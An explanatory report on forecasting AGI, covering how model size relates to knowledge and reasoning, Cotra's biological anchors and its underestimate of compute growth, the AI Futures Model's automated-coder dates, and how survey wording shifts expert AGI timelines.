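Factual knowledge doesn't follow the densing law. At a given model size, scores on Li's obscure questions rose only about a tenth as fast as the law predicts. Developers have therefore learned to get more reasoning out of each parameter, but not more facts. This is some of the best evidence for Karpathy's view, because it suggests that reasoning and knowledge are at least partly separate. However, all of these models were trained on enormous amounts of text, so the trend doesn't show how well a model would reason if it knew very little.

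### A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, two predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model beat several well-known language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper won first prize in the competition's paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

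The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working numbers several times and then uses them to revise the draft. This lets it reuse the same small network where a conventional design would need many more layers.

A closer look makes the result less impressive. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public version that scored 40% by solving 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. With a single attempt, it scored 29.25%. The model also receives an identification number with each puzzle and has a learned entry for each number. When the researchers used blank or random numbers instead, its score fell to zero. They suspect that each entry works as a key to a procedure for that puzzle, so the model might be of little use on a new puzzle without an entry.

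Even without these problems, the model can't read a sentence or use a search engine. It is closer to a chess program than to a cognitive core, and a forecaster can't infer the size of a general reasoner from it.

### The best small general models of 2026

On December 4, 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a general model with 35 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token. It scored 25 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the highest score for any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Mistral Large 4 scored only one point more despite having a trillion parameters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

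The gap to the best models is harder to judge because Artificial Analysis keeps changing its index. *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) reports a score for Anthropic's model that is 33 points above Qwen4's 25, if both scores come from the same version. But Alibaba's previous small model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on an older version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and only 20 on the version used for Qwen4.

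The size of Qwen4-35B-A3B is debatable, because its name gives 35 billion parameters but Qwen's download page lists 57 billion. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* explains that about 20 billion of the extra parameters form a table with entries for short sequences of tokens. The model looks up only the relevant entries. If the table holds many simple facts, Alibaba has already partly separated memory from reasoning, though the memory still takes up space.

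Sakana AI's 30-billion-parameter model, Sakana Namazu Small, is closer to what Karpathy has in mind. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) reports that the model scored higher on average across 25 benchmarks than an Nvidia model four times its size. It did especially well at research with a web search and at answering questions about long documents, but improved little on questions it had to answer from memory. Sakana chose the benchmarks, so the average may overstate how good the model is, but the pattern is what we would expect if looking things up can replace stored facts.

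Another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, made a similar reduction at a larger scale. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (July 2026) presents a 276-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the company's 975-billion-parameter Inkling.

Karpathy's core would have to recognise what it doesn't know, and small models are still bad at this. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B* (2026) reports how a model with 15 billion parameters did on a test of obscure facts, which gave points for correct answers and penalties for invented ones. MiniCPM5 scored −2, so its penalties slightly outweighed its points for correct answers. Qwen3.8-27B did worse, at −6.

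### Trading size for thinking time

A small model can partly make up for its size by thinking for longer. By the rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token, Qwen4-35B-A3B can write about 35 tokens with the computation Kimi K3 uses for one. It can use the extra tokens to try several approaches, check its work and start again. Roye-Azar and colleagues mention earlier research in which extra computation while answering sometimes helped as much as extra parameters.

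A smaller model can lose much of its compute advantage by writing more tokens. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 160 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, compared with a median of 43 million for open models of similar size. It uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, so the tests took about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have needed about the same amount if it had written the median number of tokens. The smaller model still needs less memory, but its parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to run.

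More computation per problem helps most when correct answers can be recognised. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 10% of its attempts and can test each program it writes. Then 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of success, using 22 times the computation of one attempt. If it has to choose an answer by voting, the gain can be much smaller. The Tiny Recursive Model needed 1,000 times the computation to go from 29% to 40%.

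A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened by thinking for longer, but it might find the year with a search engine. Goedecke argues that adding a short summary from a search takes several orders of magnitude less compute than using a model large enough to know the fact already. The saving depends on how much the model has to read. A core with a billion parameters takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to read 10,000 tokens of search results, which is as much as a model with 100 billion active parameters needs to write a 100-token answer from memory. Reading a 500-token summary instead would take the core about a twentieth of that.

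Text that a model has just read also takes up far more memory than text from its training. Patel calculated that Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, has about 0.07 bits of parameters for each token of its training text, but uses 320 kilobytes for each token it is reading. Ten thousand tokens of search results would occupy 3.2 gigabytes. A smaller model uses less per token, but a core that constantly looks things up could still need more memory for the text it reads than for its parameters, though it would make fewer mistakes. Karpathy compares what a model remembers from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and says that a model answers questions about a book much better when given the relevant chapter.

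Large models built from separate experts can also avoid wasted arithmetic, because a fact stored in an expert that isn't in use takes up memory but requires very little computation. The main advantage of a cognitive core would therefore be that it needs little memory, which matters a lot for a phone but much less for a data centre.

Search also can't replace all knowledge, because a model has to know enough to ask the right question. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may not think to look for it. And a core would do badly under a definition of AGI that tests general knowledge without tools, even if it worked well with them.

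### Why a small model may need a large teacher

Karpathy expects developers to make the core by distilling a larger and better model. Goedecke explains that this works well because the larger model gives the smaller one a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a training text contains "two plus three is five". Ordinary training penalises a model as much for predicting "5" as for predicting "sausage", because neither is the next word in the text. With distillation, the smaller model learns that "5" is nearly right and "sausage" is absurd, so it gets much more information from the same sentence.

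The teacher is also useful before training starts. Karpathy thinks we will need intelligent models to pick out the small part of the internet that teaches reasoning. But he warns that text written by models has too little variety. He says that ChatGPT has only about three jokes, and that a student trained on too much of this text gets worse.

Xiao and colleagues found that existing methods of shrinking models, including distillation, usually produced a model with a lower density than the original, meaning that it lost more ability than its smaller parameter count would justify. A distilled model can still be very good for its size.

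A small model's training compute can also be misleading because it leaves out the compute used to train and run its teacher. The earlier example model, with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose it now teaches a core with a billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. Training the core takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, and running the teacher over the same text takes another 2 × 10²⁴. A forecaster who counted only the core's training would underestimate the total compute, including the teacher's training, by a factor of more than 300.

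Nobody yet knows how to train a small model that well without a large teacher, so for now we should expect a large model to clear a given bar first and small ones to follow. A large teacher may not be necessary in principle, since people learn from other people whose brains are no bigger than their own.

### From human memory to a parameter count

The estimate of 10 to 100 gigabytes for human memory, which comes from Byrnes, can now give a rough size for a model that stores as much as a person:

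1. Ten gigabytes is 80 billion bits.
2. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes 40 billion parameters.
3. A hundred gigabytes takes ten times as many, or 400 billion.

At the same rate, Kimi K3 could store about 700 gigabytes, which is 7 to 70 times as much as a person. So a model could match a person's memory with far fewer parameters than the largest open models. However, 40 billion parameters is still 40 times the size of Karpathy's core.

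The result depends heavily on both inputs. The table also includes AI Impacts' much lower estimate that an adult remembers about a billion bits.

| Human memory | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | At 2 bits each | At 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion bits | 0.3 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
| 10 gigabytes | 22 billion | 40 billion | 80 billion |
| 100 gigabytes | 220 billion | 400 billion | 800 billion |

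If the estimate of a billion bits is right, Karpathy's core would have room for everything an adult remembers. Estimates of human memory are much more uncertain than the storage figures in the table, so better measurements of language models won't narrow the range much.

Training data could widen the range further. The rate of 2 bits applies when the model sees every fact 1,000 times in clean text. At the rate measured for facts seen 100 times among junk, storing 10 gigabytes would take 1.6 trillion parameters. But the facts in the experiment were random, while real ones are often related. Someone who knows that a person is a French judge can guess the person's language and roughly what they studied, so a model might store real knowledge in fewer bits.

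At 8 bits per parameter, which didn't reduce capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the model with 40 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes, too much for the 24-gigabyte graphics card that Byrnes had in mind. Rounding to 4 bits reduces capacity so much that the same knowledge needs 114 billion parameters and 57 gigabytes, though newer methods may lose less.

The choice of which people the model must match affects this estimate, although it hardly affected the estimates based on the brain's computation. If a model has to match ten specialists who each know 10 gigabytes, 8 of which they all share, it must cover 28 gigabytes in total, which takes 112 billion parameters to store. If it may look up nine-tenths of that knowledge, it needs only about 11 billion parameters for the rest.

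None of these figures includes the parameters needed for reasoning. If Karpathy is right, reasoning adds only about a billion, which is negligible next to 40 billion. But if Goedecke is right that good abstractions need a large model, reasoning could take more parameters than storing facts does, and nobody has measured how many those abstractions would need.

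## Turn the required computation into a date

A forecaster who has an estimate of the effective compute that AGI requires can turn it into a date with one formula:

years to wait = log(required effective compute / available effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor).

If AGI takes 1,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, and the available amount grows tenfold a year, the wait is log(1,000) / log(10), or three years. The wait depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so even a large error in the requirement may move the date by only a few years. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait. The best-known forecast of this kind now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated growth.

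### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote that forecast in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation. Her bar was a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimate of the required compute on human beings and their ancestors, although her bar isn't defined by human performance.

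It's unclear what should count as "training" a brain, so Cotra used six answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. The table is based on Epoch AI's summary. The compute figures are medians and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it counts | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
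| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

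Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is far higher than a plain count of the computation a brain does while growing up. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that count is only 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek probably used more than that to train V4.1-Flash. The median is higher partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason is that a low figure would have implied a good chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar could already transform the world.

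For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The three horizon anchors have most of the weight, and they work like this:

1. Assume that the model does as much arithmetic as a brain while handling the same amount of material. For a language model, one second of human reading is three or four words.
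2. Give the model as many parameters as existing networks with that much running compute tend to have.
3. Use scaling laws to work out how many examples a model of that size has to learn from.
4. Multiply by the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

The horizon is how much work a model must do before its performance can be judged. It can be as short as one sentence for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, but might be months for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and it ranges from one second to a billion seconds.

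The genome anchor uses the same steps with far fewer parameters and a horizon of years, as if training had to do evolution's job.

She then estimated when someone could afford the required computation. From 2025, she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and algorithms to become twice as efficient every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

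The formula gives nearly the same answer. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times that. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach the anchor after 29 years, in 2049.

### The mistake about growth

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, but says she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it has grown about 10.7-fold. (Her figure reflects a rapid scale-up she expected before 2025; her trends from 2025 are slower.) Alexander took the comparison from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data.

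The factor of 10.7 comes from multiplying a 3.6-fold yearly increase in physical compute by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she didn't account for companies letting training runs last longer. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where people have made fewer of the obvious improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

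The next table applies the formula to each anchor, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming that growth stays constant.

| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The evolution anchor requires ten trillion times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, but at the faster rate their dates are less than 13 years apart. For the medium-horizon anchor, changing only the growth rate moves the date by almost ten years.

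In 2023, Tom Davidson updated the model to include the help that AI gives to AI researchers, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox corrected this version using Epoch AI's growth figures, and it now gives 2030. This is close to what many forecasters now expect, but that doesn't confirm the model, because Crox knew how fast compute had grown since 2020, and nobody yet knows whether the model's estimate of the required compute is right.

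Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive by the date typically forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the report was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like the rate of algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used a range for that rate, such as 30% to 200% a year, her report would have given a much higher chance of AI before 2035.

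### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the approach was hopeless. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary argument with forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, we can learn very little from the brain's computation about how much a machine with a different design will need. He also expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. He offered few dates of his own, although according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he once gave even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

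One defence of Cotra is that she was estimating when brute force would be enough. Her date is then a rough upper limit, because someone might first find a method that needs less computation. That's reasonable, but it means people who used 2050 as their best guess were treating a rough upper limit as the most likely date.

In his 2026 essay, Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI earlier, but points out that no new method on the scale Yudkowsky seemed to predict has appeared. Models that reason at length before answering, introduced in 2024, sped up progress, but he considers this a small change in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. He also defends the strange anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

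A critic replied that Alexander concedes too little. Rough estimates work when each guess is within about a factor of two of the truth, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. An anchor with no real connection to the question can be wrong by any amount, and it's hard to see what the computation done by worms has to do with training a model. The critic argued that if a method produces an estimate like that, we should trust its other estimates less, even if the average looks sensible. The critic also thought that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much compute to train as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4.

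The critic is right that a sensible average doesn't show the anchors were sound. But better anchors wouldn't have corrected the forecast, because the mistake about growth was enough to make it decades too late. Reasoning models are harder to judge. A model that thinks for longer can clear a bar with less training compute, but a forecaster can count this as an algorithmic gain only after somebody has discovered and measured it, so nobody could have included it in the formula in 2020.

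### What a mistake about size costs

The table shows how many years a forecast moves if the required effective compute turns out to be higher than expected.

| Yearly growth | Ten times higher | A thousand times higher | A million times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 15.1 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |

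The first row matches the earlier example in which computing capacity doubled every nine months and algorithms stood still.

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a disagreement about parameters becomes a larger disagreement about compute. A model with one parameter per synapse would be 500 times as large as one sized to Byrnes's later estimate of what a brain stores. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, as the Chinchilla research recommends, the larger model takes 500 × 500, or 250,000, times as much compute. Even so, the two estimates lead to dates only 5.2 years apart if compute grows 10.7-fold a year, though the gap widens to 9.7 years at 3.6-fold growth.

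Growth can't stay this fast for long, because spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP would be roughly $300 billion for the United States. A company that spent $3 billion on a training run and tripled the amount every year would reach that limit in just over four years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) forecast that the growth of compute would start slowing in about four years.

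Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year for three more years and then only doubles each year. If AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute, that much will be available in 2.9 years, just before the slowdown. If it needs a million times as much, it will take 12.7 years. The thousandfold difference between these estimates moves the date by 9.8 years, but would move it by only 2.9 years if growth stayed fast. Size estimates therefore matter most to people who think AGI is still several orders of magnitude away.

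### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses Cotra's idea of effective compute but not her comparisons with biology. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecasters choose a milestone and a measure that improves with effective compute. They guess the measure's value at the milestone, then extrapolate to find the effective compute required. The model simulates how quickly effective compute grows, taking into account the help researchers get from AI.

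Its main milestone is the automated coder. An AI system qualifies if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model relied on task length as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long software tasks take people, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds with a given reliability. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it's unclear what task length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. In August 2026, they therefore added two alternatives, the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

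A simple version of the speed-up method uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. At that rate, it would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

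The starting value is uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about four times. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. If the speed-up in August was 1.04 times, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgement. These are their median dates for the automated coder:

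| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | None | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | None | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The forecasts have also moved later at times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the current model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model.

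*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revision mainly to faster growth in task length. But after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year, both with 80% reliability. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

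The August medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. Lifland's 80% range runs from June 2027 to October 2070. The AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that the late end is so distant partly because, in the model, compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years.

### The November 2026 revision

In November, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. Their scores rose by about 29 points a year instead of 15. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, but the public version of the investigation leaves out much of the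 evidence.

The AI Futures Model assumes that each index point represents the same proportional increase in effective compute, so if progress is twice as fast, a tenfold increase in the required compute delays the date by only about six months. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

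In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

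METR's finding was unlikely under the forecasters' model. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The forecasters checked their new forecast with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods all extrapolate the same recent burst of progress and several use data only from Anthropic.

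Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli also cites a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest AI models. He calculates that this is equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast, whereas Anthropic's staff had reported working 12 times as fast in informal polls. The OpenAI question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it understates the total speed-up, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

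His other objection is that an AI system could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to learn other kinds of work. METR's report contains no evidence about that. This objection seems the better reason to doubt the forecast for white-collar work. The date for a superhuman AI researcher depends more on whether the recent pace continues. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

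None of these forecasts includes an estimate of the brain's size. The model estimates the required compute from how quickly AI is approaching the milestone, so it contains no synapse figure for a forecaster to change. The forecasts still depend heavily on how the milestone is defined, as Kokotajlo's April revision showed.

### Cost, adoption and robots

The formula gives the date when somebody could train a model that clears the bar. Mowshowitz distinguishes this from the date when AI has some effect on the physical world, which could be much later.

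If the first AGI costs $1,000 to do an hour's work that a person does for $50, its price has to fall 20-fold before most employers would switch. If the price falls threefold a year, the same formula gives a wait of log(20) / log(3), or 2.7 years.

Employers also need time to adopt a system after they can afford it. A hospital, for example, has to test it, connect it to patient records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. More training compute doesn't directly speed up any of this, though a more capable system might be easier to install and trust.

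If the bar includes physical work, somebody also has to build robots. Suppose an economy needs 50 million robots, and manufacturers make 500,000 in the first year and double their output every year. They would reach 50 million during the seventh year, or sooner if AI helped them build factories faster.

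## Compare forecasts that define AGI differently

Published median dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2116. The spread comes partly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and partly from how the questions are worded. The best evidence for the effect of wording is a survey in which AI researchers were asked about nearly the same event in two ways, and the median dates were 69 years apart.

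### Every task or every job

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The forecast dates are now outdated because the survey ran in October 2023, when respondents had never used a model that reasons at length before answering.

For the tasks question, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the occupations question, 774 people estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

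Each person gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

A job consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every job by about the time they can do every task better and more cheaply than people, or earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the gap between the two dates the weirdest part of the whole exercise. Taken literally, the answers imply that machines will do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations before they can do every job.

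Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the gap should not reflect the time employers need to adopt the technology. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability.

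Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. People who got the occupations question first had to predict when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and predict when that would happen. Only the tasks question told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also may not think of a job as a set of tasks.

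The disruption assumption is unlikely to be the main cause. A modest chance that war or disaster halts research would push back the 50% date but hardly affect the 10% date, yet the wait until each date is about four times as long for occupations as for tasks. A better explanation seems to be that the occupations question makes people think of the hardest job to automate. Somebody who has just pictured a machine replacing a surgeon or a priest will probably give a later date than somebody who has only read "every task". The organisers could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before they answer the tasks question.

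The gap can't be due to chance either, because it was more than 60 years in all three surveys that used these questions (2016, 2022 and 2023).

### Years first or probabilities first

Even with a fixed definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents a set of years and asked how likely the event was by each. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. For the tasks question, the group given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while the group given probabilities put it 17 years away. The 2047 median combines the two groups, whose separate forecasts would be about 2057 and 2040.

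The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the tasks and occupations questions as if they were about one event. It concludes that the median expert sees a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Using the same kind of survey data, one journalist could therefore report that AI researchers think full automation is 50% likely by 2047, and another that they think it is 20% likely by 2048. Anyone who cites 2047 would do well to at least mention 2116.

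### A panel of experts: 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a much more careful definition. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In the panel's eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

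- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Fixing human performance at its 2025 level keeps AI's help to professionals from raising the bar.

The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance passes 50% about halfway between those years, in 2057. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies medians from two different questions, but 2050 is still several years too early as an unconditional median.

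Panelists were also predicting a slightly unusual event: when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might happen some time after a system first met the conditions. Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because, for an earlier wave, it had treated the expected share of panelists who would choose a description of AI progress as the probability that the description was correct. If everyone expects 30% of the panel to say that progress has been rapid, they are predicting that this will be a minority view, which is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

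A footnote on the eighth wave's page gives another definition, a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That bar is higher because it replaces the 90th percentile with the best person, but lower because it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation.

### Two Metaculus questions: 2027 and 2030

The forecasting site Metaculus has an easier and a harder AGI question. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the easier question and November 8, 2030 for the harder one. About 1,800 people had answered the easier question and about 1,900 the harder one.

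The easier question requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. It must hold a convincing text conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns in a set of sentences called the Winograd Schema Challenge, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to play the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image.

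Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had already passed all of these except the Atari game. But he credited the passes to three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to meet for a model trained on much of the internet. The remaining wait may depend less on AI progress than on whether someone builds and tests a system under these rules.

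The harder question has criteria that "at least some humans" can meet, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. One is passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges deliberately ask difficult questions. The question also has a robotics requirement.

In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and June 2033 for the harder one. In roughly a year, the easier question's median moved by only six weeks and the harder one's by more than two and a half years, so someone who followed only the easier question would have missed a large change of opinion.

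Forecasts also differ in whether they report an average or a median. The copy of the harder question showed an average date of early 2036. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast for that question ran from March 2028 to October 2036, with much more of that range after the median than before it. A forecast with that shape has a later average than median, so the reported dates can differ even when the forecasters agree.

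### Full automation and cognitive labour

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects forecasts from 15 sources, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Metaculus community. The forecasts share one definition, under which most purely cognitive labour must be "automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The tracker gives a median for each forecaster but no combined median.

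FutureSearch admits that attributing this definition to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch". Metaculus is a clear case, because its harder question includes robotics and does not cover most work. The dates in the tracker are therefore hard to compare. The tracker is more useful for seeing how each person's view has changed, as long as that person kept the same definition. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

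Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for "full automation", but doesn't say whether this includes physical work. In an interview with Patel the year before, Erdil talked about automating "literally everything" that people can do remotely, and Patel described his forecast as another 30 years away. Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at the time, replied that the date depends on whether one means everything or most things. Erdil's forecast has moved about 15 years earlier if he meant the same event both times, and his view has changed even more if full automation now includes physical work.

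The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, includes a scorecard of open predictions. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI. Another is specific enough to test with a contest: it predicts that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models with equal time and compute.

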